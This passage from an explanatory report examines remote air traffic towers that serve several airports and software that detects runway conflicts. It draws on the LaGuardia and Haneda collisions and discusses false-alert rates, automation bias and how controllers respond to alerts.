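The first trials involved very little traffic. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Remote tower for two low-density airports* describes a live trial in which one person in Bodø provided flight information to both Røst airport and the heliport on Værøy. The researchers deliberately chose quiet sites, so the trial showed that the arrangement could work but provided little evidence about frequent clashes.

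An Irish trial went further: a controller in Dublin served both Cork and Shannon. EASA refers operators to the trial's report for guidance on handling simultaneous movements, and used it for the advice about radio frequencies.

In a simulation at DLR's site in Braunschweig, one controller handled three Hungarian airports with a total of 30 movements an hour. IFATCA notes that most of this traffic was at Budapest, while Debrecen had much less and Pápa is a military airfield, so the simulation resembled one fairly busy airport with two quiet ones added. One controller quoted by IFATCA said the concept needed much more research to become "really safe, useful and efficient". Another enjoyed the simulation but expected the concept to need intensive technical development.

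The current Norwegian trial is more informative because it involves real flights over a long period, but it cannot show that serious incidents are as rare as at conventional towers. The eight airports together have perhaps 80,000 movements a year at most. If all of them took place in multiple mode for a year without a category C runway incursion, the true rate could still be as high as 37 per million movements, at 95% confidence, compared with about 12 per million in the FAA's data from conventional towers. Avinor can learn more from smaller errors, such as messages to the wrong airport that somebody corrected, and from how often officers had to hand over an airport.

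### What European guidance allows and the FAA leaves out

EASA permits multiple mode in principle, but only when circumstances allow and there is "certainty" that the controller can manage the workload and complexity. It sets no maximum number of airports or movements. The operator must make a local safety case, and the national regulator decides whether to accept it. EASA's 2023 guidance was still current in January 2026, according to its *Easy Access Rules for Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but remote towers must follow the same binding rules as conventional ones.

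EASA's support for multiple mode rests on tests at two low-density airports, where usually only one aircraft is moving at a time. The tests combined airports with the same type of service, so EASA makes no recommendation about pairing an airport that has controllers with one that has information officers. It recommends that operators first gain experience with one airport per controller.

Controllers need a separate qualification for each airport, whether they switch between airports or serve them at the same time. They must work enough hours at each airport to keep that qualification. EASA says experience so far indicates that a controller can safely maintain three qualifications.

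The FAA limited its assessment and draft requirements to single-airport designs, but this doesn't mean it found centres serving several airports unsafe. It probably took the simpler case first, since approving even a single-airport design took it years.

Extending the assessment to several airports would take substantial new work. None of the 15 hazards the FAA's panel rated involves confusing one airport with another. The estimate of 60 to 120 seconds to reach ATC-Zero was for one airport. The FAA's figures on how often controllers stop an incursion from getting worse come from conventional towers, where controllers were not watching a second airport.

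### The staffing case and the controllers' objections

The staffing case starts from the low traffic at many small airports. An airport with 10,000 movements a year, open 16 hours a day, averages fewer than two an hour, but somebody has to be on duty throughout. SESAR's research suggests that up to 25% fewer controllers could handle the same traffic in multiple mode. Bodø employed 58 people in April 2025, so a 25% reduction there would mean about 14 fewer.

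A centre may save some staff even without multiple mode. According to Duestad, Bodø had 18 employees for four airports in spring 2022 and 58 for 14 airports three years later, a fall from 4.5 per airport to about 4.1. But a 2019 report by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, quoted by IFATCA, concluded that centres must serve airports simultaneously to achieve their full savings. This gives operators a financial reason to adopt multiple mode, and IFATCA's members worry that some are doing so before anyone has studied it properly.

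Bored people can stop looking for new information, and giving each person more traffic might also reduce that boredom. However, Duestad warns that multiple mode will still have long periods without traffic. An officer could therefore have too little to do for an hour and then have two airports needing attention at once.

Organisations representing controllers, transport workers and pilots oppose simultaneous service. Affiliates of the ITF, an international transport workers' federation, said they were "categorically opposed" because it could seriously distract controllers. The pilots' associations IFALPA and ECA reject it over unresolved concerns about human performance and communication, according to IFALPA's *Remote Towers*. They also warn that if one centre fails, both a flight's destination and its alternate airport could close. EASA suggests that governments could respond by requiring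 an airport with an independent service within a certain distance.

IFATCA has opposed multiple mode since 2014. It says it found no documents supporting EASA's statement that there was already enough information to introduce the practice safely. EASA does cite several SESAR trials, so the dispute is mainly about how far results from simulations and very quiet airports apply elsewhere. The critics have the stronger argument where airports are busy or handle private flights, but the Norwegian trial is a reasonable next step for quiet airports with scheduled flights.

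IFATCA still does not accept the practice, but it has softened its approach because it decided that a flat refusal could exclude controllers from discussions about the rules. Its *DATS* (2026) reports that IFATCA now has seats on ICAO and EASA expert groups.

Some supporters of remote towers suggest that each controller handle only one airport at a time. *Advancing remote air traffic control tower deployment in the United States*, from the American think tank Reason Foundation, proposes centres where controllers qualify at several airports, so that a centre could move staff to wherever it needs them without dividing anyone's attention. This would save less money than having one controller handle several airports at once, because each airport would still need its own controller whenever it had traffic.

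## How software tracks aircraft and predicts runway conflicts

A controller can look at only one part of an airfield at a time, even when handling a single airport. The main safety benefit of adding software to a tower is that it can monitor every camera continuously, including during an hour without traffic, when a controller's attention can drift. It can alert the controller to a truck at one end of the runway while they are watching an arrival at the other.

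To give a useful warning, the software has to use camera images and radio signals to predict that two things will be on the runway at the same time. Many of the radio signals come from transponders, which transmit the identity of an aircraft or vehicle. An error at any step in this process affects all the later steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
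| Detection | One camera image | A box around each object, with a class and a score | Tiny or unfamiliar objects, glare, unfamiliar weather |
| Tracking | Boxes from successive images | A path and speed for each object | Buildings or other aircraft that hide the object |
| Combination | Paths from cameras, radar and radio receivers | One position for each object | Clocks out of step, vehicles close together |
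| Identification | Positions, transponder codes, flight plans | A call sign for each object | No transponder |
| Prediction | Positions, speeds, a map of the airfield | Expected times on the runway | A missed turn-off or a sudden stop |
| Alert | Expected times | A warning or silence | A badly chosen safety margin |

### Finding objects in the picture

The detector is usually a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers train a neural network on many airfield images in which people have drawn boxes around aircraft and vehicles, adjusting the network until its own boxes closely match the hand-drawn ones. In service, the network gives each object a class, such as "aircraft", and a confidence score. The software discards any box that scores below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold removes more false detections but also discards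 more real objects.

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes because it processes so many images. At 25 frames a second, one camera produces 1.44 million frames in a 16-hour day. If the detector reported an object that wasn't there in one frame out of 10,000, it would make 144 false detections a day on that camera and more than 1,100 across eight cameras.

Small objects are the hardest to find. A light aircraft two nautical miles away covered about one pixel of the Braunschweig panorama, and training the software cannot restore detail that the camera didn't record. Quiet airports have many aircraft flying under visual flight rules, which CANSO notes are often small and hard to detect. CANSO also notes that some airports may need extra sensors or cameras for vehicles.

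A network can also fail on anything missing from its training images. One trained mostly in clear weather may miss an aircraft in blowing snow, or give a wrong answer a high confidence score. It may not mark a deer if nobody labelled deer in its training images. An older method compares each image with a background image and marks whatever has changed, so it can find a deer without being trained on deer. But moving shadows and swaying grass also trigger it, and a parked truck gradually becomes part of the background. Using both methods covers some of these gaps.

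### Following objects from frame to frame

The tracker predicts where each known object should appear in the next image, finds the new detection box that fits best, and updates its estimate of the object's speed. It starts a new track only after an object has appeared in several images. This adds a short delay but removes most mistakes that appear in only one image, though not a reflection that stays in the same place for a minute.

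When an aircraft taxis behind a hangar, the tracker has to estimate its position. If the tracker stops estimating too early, the aircraft disappears from the software's picture of the airfield. If it continues too long, it may show the aircraft still moving along its old path after the aircraft has turned off or stopped. When two aircraft overlap in the image, the tracker can also attach each call sign to the wrong aircraft.

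A single camera measures direction much better than distance. The software can estimate distance by assuming that an object is on level ground, because distant objects then appear closer to the horizon. A small error in the measured angle produces this error in distance:

distance error ≈ distance² × angle error in radians ÷ camera height

With a camera 30 metres up, an error of one Braunschweig pixel makes the distance wrong by about 5 metres at a range of 500 metres and 19 metres at one kilometre. The sideways error at one kilometre is only about 0.6 metres. The method assumes the aircraft is on the ground, so it doesn't work for one in the air. One camera therefore gives a poor estimate of when an arriving aircraft will reach the runway, which is the most important input to a conflict test.

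### Adding radar and radio signals

Surface radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. It can detect a truck that transmits nothing, but it cannot identify the truck and may show vehicles that are close together as one. The FAA installed a new surface radar at Newark in August 2026 to replace 30-year-old technology, according to *Major US airport getting new tech to prevent runway incidents* (Revell, 2026).

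Multilateration calculates an aircraft's position from the times at which its transponder signal reaches several ground receivers. The time difference between two receivers places the aircraft on a curve, and curves from other pairs cross it at the aircraft's position. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured difference in distance by about 30 metres. ADS-B instead relies on the position the aircraft reports, which spoofing can falsify. Aircraft often use the same transponder for both, so one failure can remove an aircraft from both systems.

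The software converts all these measurements to the same map and time, then groups the ones that belong to the same object. When combining them, it usually gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. Suppose a camera places a truck 110 metres from the runway centreline, with a typical error of 20 metres, and radar places it at 100 metres, with a typical error of 5. Weighting each by the inverse square of its error gives the radar 16 times as much influence, and the combined estimate is 100.6 metres.

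Working out which camera and radar measurements belong to the same aircraft is harder than averaging them. If the camera picture is late, a moving aircraft appears behind its radar position, and the software may treat it as two aircraft. Accurate time stamps allow the software to correct for the delay.

The software finds an aircraft's call sign by matching its transponder code or ADS-B message to a flight plan. If it finds no match, it can still warn of a conflict with the unidentified object, but the controller must work out whom to call. CANSO suggests that airports with surveillance could require nearby aircraft to carry transponders. This would not help with wildlife or vehicles without transponders.

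### The conflict test

A simple test treats the runway as a space that only one aircraft or vehicle may use at a time. Suppose an arriving aircraft will reach the threshold in A seconds and then occupy the runway for R seconds. Another object will enter the runway in E seconds and leave it in L seconds, so E is zero if it is already there. M is a safety margin. The software then follows these steps:

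1. Divide the arriving aircraft's distance from the threshold by its ground speed to get A.
2. Predict E and L for every other object that is on the runway or heading towards it.
3. Record a conflict if E < A + R and L + M > A.
4. Repeat the test whenever new positions arrive.
5. Give an alert if the conflict lasts for several updates, or immediately if A is already short.

An aircraft one nautical mile out at 120 knots will reach the threshold in 30 seconds. With R also at 30 seconds, which the FAA considers typical for a landing or take-off, and a margin of 10 seconds, the test gives these results:

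| Other object | Enters in (E) | Leaves in (L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed aircraft about to turn off | Already there | 15 seconds | No alert |
| Landed aircraft that has missed its turn-off | Already there | 35 seconds | Alert |
| Truck crossing now | 5 seconds | 17 seconds | No alert |
| Truck that has broken down on the runway | Already there | Unknown | Alert |
| Truck due to cross after the landing | 40 seconds | 52 seconds | Alert |

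The last case may be a nuisance alert, a warning that is technically correct or plausible but needs no action, because the landing aircraft might already have passed the point where the truck will cross. To recognise this, the software has to predict where along the runway each object will be, and when.

The margin also affects the number of nuisance alerts. If M were 20 seconds, the software would alert in all five cases, including two routine ones. If M were zero, it would not alert even if the runway was due to clear one second before the aircraft arrived.

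Predicting what happens on the ground is often harder than predicting the arrival. If the arriving aircraft averaged 110 knots instead of 120, it would arrive less than three seconds later. But an aircraft waiting beside the runway might stay there for a minute or start rolling immediately, and its position alone isn't enough to predict which. Software that also receives the controller's clearances could detect conflicting ones before anyone moves.

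### Rule-based alerts and the LaGuardia collision

Older runway-alert systems apply hand-written rules to tracks from radar and transponders. The best known in the United States is ASDE-X, which is used at 35 airports, according to Fortune (2026). It shows controllers where aircraft and vehicles are and sounds an alarm when it predicts a possible collision. According to FOD News, its data sources include surface radar, multilateration and ADS-B.

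On 22 March 2026, a controller at New York's LaGuardia Airport cleared a fire truck to cross a runway where an Air Canada Express jet was about to land. ASDE-X gave no alert, and the jet hit the truck. Both pilots were killed and 39 people went to hospital, according to *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

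The truck was in a group of seven vehicles without transponders, and the system could not match radar returns to steady tracks, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. The FAA's technical centre explained that the vehicles kept merging and separating in the data, which prevented a high-confidence track (AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026)). The failure was therefore in tracking and combination, since no conflict test can warn about a truck that is missing from its input.

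Another automatic system, the red runway entrance lights that tell drivers and pilots not to enter, did work, but the truck drove past them. Reuters (2026) reported that the lights stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. They are designed to turn off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing. The lights respond to the aircraft using the runway, so they did not need to track the truck, whereas a collision alarm must track both.

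It is unclear whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. The truck entered the runway less than 20 seconds before impact, and the NTSB's chair said investigators needed to study the question further (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The controller had noticed the danger and repeatedly told the truck to stop, so an alarm would have helped only if it had come earlier. In May 2025, the FAA had urged airports with this type of system to fit transponders to their vehicles.

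A camera can detect a truck that has no transponder, so a learned detector might have supplied the missing track. But a line of vehicles that overlap in a night-time image is also hard to track by camera.

### Learned prediction

Neural networks can also replace the rules that predict where objects will go. For *DESCENT*, Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026) trained networks on recorded movements at ten American airports. The networks take ten seconds of aircraft and vehicle positions, plus a map of the runways and taxiways, and predict four possible paths for one object over the next 50 seconds, with a probability for each. The system does not process camera images, so the study did not test detection.

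DESCENT selects the parts of the map that an object could reach. An aircraft about to take off may soon be at the far end of the runway, while a nearby taxiway may be irrelevant to it. In a comparison at three airports, this method had an average error of 63 metres for 50-second predictions, compared with 92 metres when the network used all of the map within 300 metres.

For the objects most likely to be near a conflict point, the model's average error across eight airports was 16 metres when predicting 20 seconds ahead and 67 metres at 50 seconds. An earlier learned model had errors of 19 and 105 metres. A vehicle taxiing at 15 knots covers 16 metres in about two seconds and 67 metres in almost nine, which is nearly all of the 10-second margin in the conflict test.

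The score understates the real uncertainty because it uses whichever of the four predicted paths turned out to be closest, and in live use that path cannot be identified in advance. If the network gave a 10% probability to a path that enters the runway, the software would still have to determine whether to sound an alarm. The test also used objects near possible conflict points, few of which were likely to be in real conflicts.

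DESCENT made predictions for 32 objects in 0.03 seconds, so computing speed is less of a concern than whether it would work at other airports. When the researchers trained one network on all ten airports together, it did nearly as well as separate networks, with an average error of 42 metres instead of 38 for randomly chosen objects. But they tested it at the same airports, all of which have heavy airline traffic, so the results do not show how it would perform at a small airport with student pilots.

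### Why most alerts may be false

Runway conflicts are so rare that even a small false-alert rate produces many more false alerts than real ones. In the FAA's data from conventional towers without surface radar, controllers caused about 3.3 category C incursions per million take-offs and landings. Suppose software detected all of these and gave one false alert per thousand operations, or 1,000 per million:

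share of alerts that are real = 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 1,000) ≈ 0.33%, or about one in 300

An airport with 50,000 movements a year would have about one false alert a week and one real alert every six years. Controllers might start to ignore the alerts long before a real one occurred.

The share of alerts that are real depends on which events should trigger one. Including category C incursions caused by pilots, vehicles and pedestrians raises the rate to 12.3 per million, so about one alert in 82 would be real. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) reports 29.4 incursions of all severities per million operations at American airports with towers between the 2008 and 2024 fiscal years. Counting all of these would make one alert in 35 real, but many posed no immediate danger, so some of the alerts would be nuisances.

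Incursion rates also vary widely between airports. Kolomiiets estimates that an airport one standard deviation above the average has 2.84 times the national rate. With the same software, about one alert in 13 would be real there. Incursion records leave out mistakes that controllers corrected before anyone entered the runway, so the share of useful alerts could be higher than these figures suggest.

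Requiring two sensors to agree can remove most false alerts. Suppose each sensor would detect 95% of controller-caused conflicts and give one false alert per thousand operations:

| When the software gives an alert | False alerts per million operations | Conflicts missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 320 |
| Either of two sensors | About 2,000 | 0.25% | 1 in 610 |
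| Both sensors, with independent errors | 1 | 10% | 3 in 4 |
| Both sensors, with 1% of false alerts shared | 11 | 10% | 1 in 5 |
| Both sensors, with 10% of false alerts shared | 101 | 10% | 1 in 35 |

Checking that two sensors agree helps prevent false alerts about non-existent objects much more than false alerts caused by bad predictions. The benefit depends on how often both sensors are wrong for the same reason. A camera and a radar are unlikely to detect the same non-existent truck. But if both correctly locate an aircraft and the software wrongly predicts that it will miss its turn-off, their agreement doesn't prevent the false alert.

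Requiring the sensors to agree also doubles the share of conflicts missed in this example, from 5% to 10%. The increase is much greater if one sensor cannot detect the object at all. A rule requiring both a camera and ADS-B to confirm each object would miss every truck without a transmitter. Better software would account for what each sensor can detect, so it would not treat a missing ADS-B signal as evidence that the truck was not there.

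### What current programmes and trials have measured

The FAA is installing several simpler systems at other airports. The Surface Awareness Initiative displays ADS-B positions on an airport map, while Approach Runway Verification warns when an arriving aircraft is lined up with the wrong surface. The Runway Incursion Device is a memory aid. The controller presses a button to mark a runway as occupied, and a red light flashes until the runway is clear, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA expands runway safety technology to 74 airports*.

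| System | Source of its information | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASDE-X | Radar and transponders | 35 airports |
| Surface Awareness Initiative | ADS-B | 100 towers, with 44 more planned by the end of the year |
| Approach Runway Verification | Tracks of arriving aircraft | More than 260 facilities |
| Runway Incursion Device | The controller | More than 56 towers |

The figures for the last three come from *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push* (Walsh, 2026). They show how quickly the FAA is installing the equipment, but not how many conflicts it detects or how often it gives false alerts. The FAA says the Surface Awareness Initiative shows aircraft and vehicles equipped with ADS-B, so a truck without ADS-B would not appear, a gap like the one at LaGuardia.

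Airport trials have not filled this gap in the evidence. In 2019, NATS tested camera software at Heathrow that detected when an arriving aircraft had left the runway. NATS wanted to avoid slowing landings when low cloud hid the runway from the 87-metre tower. The trial was non-operational, and confirming that an expected aircraft has left is easier than noticing an unexpected truck. In October 2026, Honeywell and Phoenix's aviation department announced plans to study cockpit alerts for collisions with ground vehicles at three airports (Daleo (2026), in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*). These alerts go directly to pilots, which saves the time a controller would need to pass on a warning.

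Neither the FAA's deployment figures nor DESCENT provides a miss rate or a false-alert rate, so the one-in-a-thousand figure remains an assumption. An airport could test it fairly quickly. If the software ran for 3,000 movements without a false alert, the airport could be 95% confident that the false-alert rate was no higher than about one per thousand.

Measuring missed conflicts is much harder. To show with the same confidence that software detects at least 95% of conflicts, testers would need it to detect 59 in a row. At 3.3 conflicts per million operations, that would take about 18 million take-offs and landings. Testers therefore have to stage conflicts with real vehicles, replay recorded incidents or use simulations, and then show that these tests resemble what happens in service.

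### What the FAA's hazard analysis leaves out

The FAA's 2021 assessment of visual-only systems rated hazards only for required functions. It treated tracking boxes and overlays as optional, so it did not rate their hazards. The FAA said it would consider those when it reviewed each manufacturer's design. Its June 2024 draft also sets no requirements for combining the camera picture with radar, ADS-B or multilateration.

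The 15 hazards therefore do not include an alarm failing to sound during a conflict or a label being attached to the wrong aircraft. These functions are optional, but their failures can still cause harm because controllers may come to rely on them. A manufacturer that adds them needs separate evidence about their failures, including cases where the camera picture is correct but the information drawn on it is false.

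## How controllers respond to automated warnings and advice

A correct warning prevents a collision only if somebody acts on it in time. At Tokyo's Haneda Airport on 2 January 2024, control tower displays showed a warning about two aircraft for 67 seconds before they collided. A Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed and hit a Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died, while all 379 on the airliner escaped.

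### The warning at Haneda

The times below come from the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024). It was dark, and one tower controller was handling the runway.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | The controller clears the A350 to land, about five nautical miles out |
| 17:45:14 | The controller tells the Coast Guard crew they are "number one" and should taxi to the holding point, short of the runway |
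| 17:46:11 | A radar controller asks for closer spacing between later arrivals; the tower controller checks the surface display and declines |
| 17:46:13 | The Coast Guard aircraft crosses the holding line |
| 17:46:20 | The warning begins |
| 17:46:46 | The Coast Guard aircraft lines up on the runway centreline |
| 17:47:12 | A coordinator at the radar facility asks the tower what is happening with the A350 |
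| 17:47:27 | The aircraft collide |
| 17:47:28 | The warning ends |

The Coast Guard crew read back the instruction correctly, but the captain remembered being given permission to enter the runway and wait there. The tower controller saw the aircraft heading for the holding point, turned to other traffic and did not realise that it had gone past that point.

At Haneda, the monitoring software turned the runway yellow on the surface display and changed the colour of both aircraft's labels, but it made no sound. Afterwards, the tower controller could not say whether the warning had appeared, and neither the ground controller nor the tower coordinator remembered seeing it. All three had a low opinion of the system. Its designers had added margins for position errors, so it sometimes gave a warning when two aircraft were not going to occupy the runway together. The coordinator did not normally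 expect to act on a warning. Haneda had no rules for responding to one, no training course on the system and no written explanation of how it worked.

The controllers may have failed to notice the warning, or they may have learned to disregard it. Adding a sound would help more if they had failed to notice it than if they had learned to disregard it. The tower controller looked at the surface display at about the time the warning began, but to see how many departures were due rather than to check the runway.

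The coordinator at the radar facility did notice on a screen that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway, and wondered whether the A350 would go around. But the coordinator asked only what was happening with the A350. The tower controller could see it approaching normally and did not understand the question. A direct statement that the runway was occupied, fifteen seconds before the collision, might have been enough to prevent it.

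In its second interim report (2025), the JTSB compares the system with the conflict alert involved in a 2001 accident, in which an airliner manoeuvred suddenly to avoid another aircraft and people on board were injured. Controllers then also had no rules for responding to the alert, and nobody had taught them that it might not work as expected. The JTSB is examining whether Japan's aviation bureau had an effective way to evaluate such systems after introducing them and to hear controllers' complaints.

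Within days of the collision, Japan's transport minister announced that staff would watch the warning display constantly, Nordot reported. On 31 October 2024 the transport ministry (MLIT) added a sound to the warning and ended the constant watch, according to its table of progress on safety measures. The ministry planned to add a second, more urgent display and sound by the end of March 2026, after adjusting the settings at each airport.

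In September 2026, Japan told a regional aviation conference that it had strengthened the alerts at its major airports, but did not say whether the second stage was in use. Its paper, *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions in Response to the Accident* (2026), also describes a new coordinating position, with 56 controllers across seven airports, and a requirement for position transmitters on vehicles that approach runways. The JTSB's investigation was still open. Neither the ministry's table nor the conference paper reports what share of alerts are nuisances or how quickly controllers respond, so the effect of the new sound is unknown.

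### How a shift can go wrong

Controllers adapt to automated detectors, so pairing a good controller with a good detector doesn't simply combine their abilities. A controller could adapt in several ways during a single shift at a tower with a runway alarm and software that suggests the order of arrivals.

Alert fatigue means that people respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alerts that needed no action. For example, if an alarm sounds several times early in a shift for aircraft that are already turning off the runway, the controller might silence the fifth alarm before looking up.

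When traffic is light and the alarm stays silent, a controller may scan the runway less often, expecting the alarm to sound if anything is there. Researchers call this reduced monitoring "complacency". It can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough checking. For example, the controller may clear an aircraft for take-off without noticing a truck that the software has missed, or accept a suggested landing order that puts a fast aircraft close behind a slow one.

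After an hour of accepting suggestions, the controller may also lose situation awareness, an accurate understanding of where the traffic is and what it will do next. The controller knows which aircraft the software has put first but has not thought about the others. If a pilot then reports engine trouble, the controller has to work out the whole traffic situation before changing the order.

Controllers who rarely sequence arrivals without software may become slower at it over months, and nobody may notice until the software fails when traffic is heavy.

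### What experiments and real alerts show

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a decision aid that detected conflicts between aircraft in a simulation of "free flight", where pilots share responsibility for choosing routes and keeping their aircraft apart. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

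The controllers in the second experiment were capable of finding the conflict, so they probably watched less closely when they had help. The finding concerns only one conflict, so it shows that an aid can make detection worse but not how often this would happen in service.

How people adapt to alerts depends on which mistakes the software makes. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. False alarms reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), while missed conflicts reduce reliance. Raising the alert threshold to remove false alarms may therefore improve responses to alerts, but it will also cause more missed conflicts when controllers are relying on the system's silence.

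Field data from American radar control do not show a cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts about possible mid-air conflicts, using recorded aircraft tracks to judge whether each alert was true and how the controller responded. They found that 45% were false, with rates between 28% and 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded later. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), found that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more losses of separation.

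*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an earlier FAA study, compared the timing of alerts with recordings of what controllers said. The FAA had requested the work after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The sample included 607 conflict alerts. Controllers gave no response to 62% of those in en route control and 44% of those in terminal facilities, which handle traffic nearer airports. None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

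Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. This is much higher than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues classed as false, mainly because the two groups counted different things. An alert can correctly predict a conflict and still be unnecessary if the controller has already dealt with it. In both studies, controllers had often acted before the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers, but their data do not show that this had happened. The two studies may also share data, since both cover five en route facilities and Allendoerfer and colleagues thank Wickens in their FAA report for comments on their analysis.

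The result from en route control may not apply to a runway alarm, for several reasons. More than half of the alerts in the 2009 study were true, whereas a runway alarm with one false alert per thousand operations could produce about 300 false alerts for each real conflict caused by a controller. En route controllers also see alerts on the radar display they are already watching, while a tower controller may be looking at the runway when a warning appears on a separate screen, as at Haneda. Finally, en route alerts often concern conflicts the controller has already noticed, but a runway alarm is most valuable when the controller has not noticed anything.

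In the 2009 study, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise. This is a warning for towers because controllers used the software poorly in the cases where its help was probably most useful.

### When two small error rates do not multiply

Suppose a controller working alone misses 1% of conflicts, and software also misses 1%. If the controller looks just as carefully with the software as without it, and their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000 conflicts (0.01 × 0.01).

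Now suppose the controller responds to every alert but often accepts silence without looking. The number of missed conflicts then depends on how often this happens:

share of conflicts missed = s × [t + (1 − t) × c]

Here, s is the software's miss rate, c is the controller's miss rate when looking, and t is the share of cases without a warning in which the controller doesn't look.

| Silences accepted without looking (t) | Conflicts missed per 10,000 |
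|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10% | 10.9 |
| 50% | 50.5 |
| 90% | 90.1 |
| All | 100 |

If the controller usually trusts the software's silence, with t at 90%, the two together miss about 90 conflicts in 10,000. That is 90 times as many as if their errors were independent, and only about 10% fewer than the controller would miss alone. A controller who ignores every alert is in effect working alone and misses 100 in 10,000. The software helps most when the controller responds to its alerts and gives no weight to its silence, which is hard to do for a whole shift.

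A controller using weaker software can miss more conflicts than one working alone. If the controller alone would miss 1% of conflicts, the software misses 5%, and the controller accepts the software's silence without checking 90% of the time, together they miss about 4.5%. At these error rates, the controller would do better without the software once they accept its silence more than about 19% of the time.

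Experience will not correct controllers' habit of assuming that no warning means no conflict, because conflicts are too rare. At an airport where controllers cause a conflict about once every six years, software that misses 1% of conflicts would miss one about every 600 years. A controller could therefore work there for a whole career without seeing the software miss one.

The controller and the software can also miss the same conflicts when the controller never takes the absence of a warning to mean there is no conflict, because the same situations may be hard for both. Suppose 2% of conflicts are hard, and the controller and the software each miss 30% of those and 1% of conflicts overall. Both will miss the same 18 or so conflicts in 10,000, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

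The LaGuardia collision of March 2026 shows how one event can add to a controller's work and also leave an alarm unable to warn of a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), an aircraft had declared an emergency near a terminal after two rejected take-offs. The ground controller was coordinating the response, so the local controller was giving instructions on both radio frequencies. The emergency also brought out seven vehicles that the software could not track, and the surface display showed only two targets for them. The NTSB has not said that the controller was relying on the alarm, so the collision is not evidence of misplaced trust in it.

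### Why advice is harder to check than an alert

An alert directs the controller's attention to a possible problem, and the controller can often check the alert with one look. Advice such as "land the second aircraft first" proposes a solution. To check it properly, the controller has to consider the alternatives, which takes much of the time the advice was supposed to save.

Controllers may also reject good advice. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, studied whether they are more willing to accept automated solutions that resemble their own. In a radar simulation, some of the advice was a disguised replay of how the controller had solved the same conflict earlier, and some was a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted advice based on their own solutions more often, but still rejected some of it.

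A developer could use this finding to train software on each controller's past decisions. That might increase acceptance, but the software could also reproduce the controller's mistakes, and a tool meant to catch errors should give advice that sometimes differs from the user's judgment. If a controller tends to leave too little room behind slow aircraft, software trained on those decisions may recommend the same spacing, and the controller will see nothing wrong.

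The experiments by Westin and by Metzger and Parasuraman used radar tasks, and neither tested a learned component in a tower. An operator introducing advice from a learned component would need to test it with tower controllers, and the test should include wrong advice. If the test measured only how often controllers accept advice, accepting wrong advice because of automation bias would improve the result.

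### What could keep the controller checking

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend alerts that become more noticeable as danger increases. According to the JTSB, controllers at New Chitose Airport in Japan, where the defence ministry runs the tower, have had three levels of warning sound since 2013. With staged alerts, a quiet first warning can come early, even if some are nuisance alerts, and the loud final warning can be rare enough for controllers to take seriously. The final warning must still leave time to act. If a controller needs five seconds to look and decide and three to speak, and the pilot needs five to begin climbing, a final warning 13 seconds before a collision leaves no time to spare.

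The FAA study also recommends a snooze function, which silences an alert but brings it back if the situation gets worse. Giving the software the controller's clearances can also reduce nuisance alerts, because the software then does not warn about a conflict the controller has just resolved. Adding sounds could make alert fatigue worse. In *Measures Taken Following the Accident on the Runway at Haneda Airport* (2024), Japan told ICAO that new safety measures should not create other risks.

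Controllers also need a rule for what to do when an alert sounds. One option is to send the arriving aircraft around first and look for the cause afterwards. This would have prevented the collision at Haneda if the controllers had noticed the warning, but it also means that false alerts can cause unnecessary go-arounds. At an airport with 25,000 landings a year, one false alert a week would cause up to 52 of them, or about one for every 480 landings. The rule is therefore practical only for a final warning stage with few false alerts.

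Marking the areas where the software cannot be trusted to give a warning would be more useful than displaying a confidence percentage beside every aircraft, which would take time to read and could be misleadingly high. At LaGuardia, such a mark would have shown that the software could not track the vehicles on that taxiway, so the absence of a warning there was not evidence of safety. The marks only help if they are uncommon, because controllers will probably ignore them if half the airfield is marked every rainy night.

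Regular work without automated warnings and advice maintains controllers' skills and shows how much they have come to depend on the software. Switching off an alarm during live traffic removes a real protection, so controllers should practise without alarms in a simulator. An operator can switch off advice during live work when traffic is light and a second controller is watching. Comparing each controller's unaided results across sessions would show whether the practice is frequent enough.

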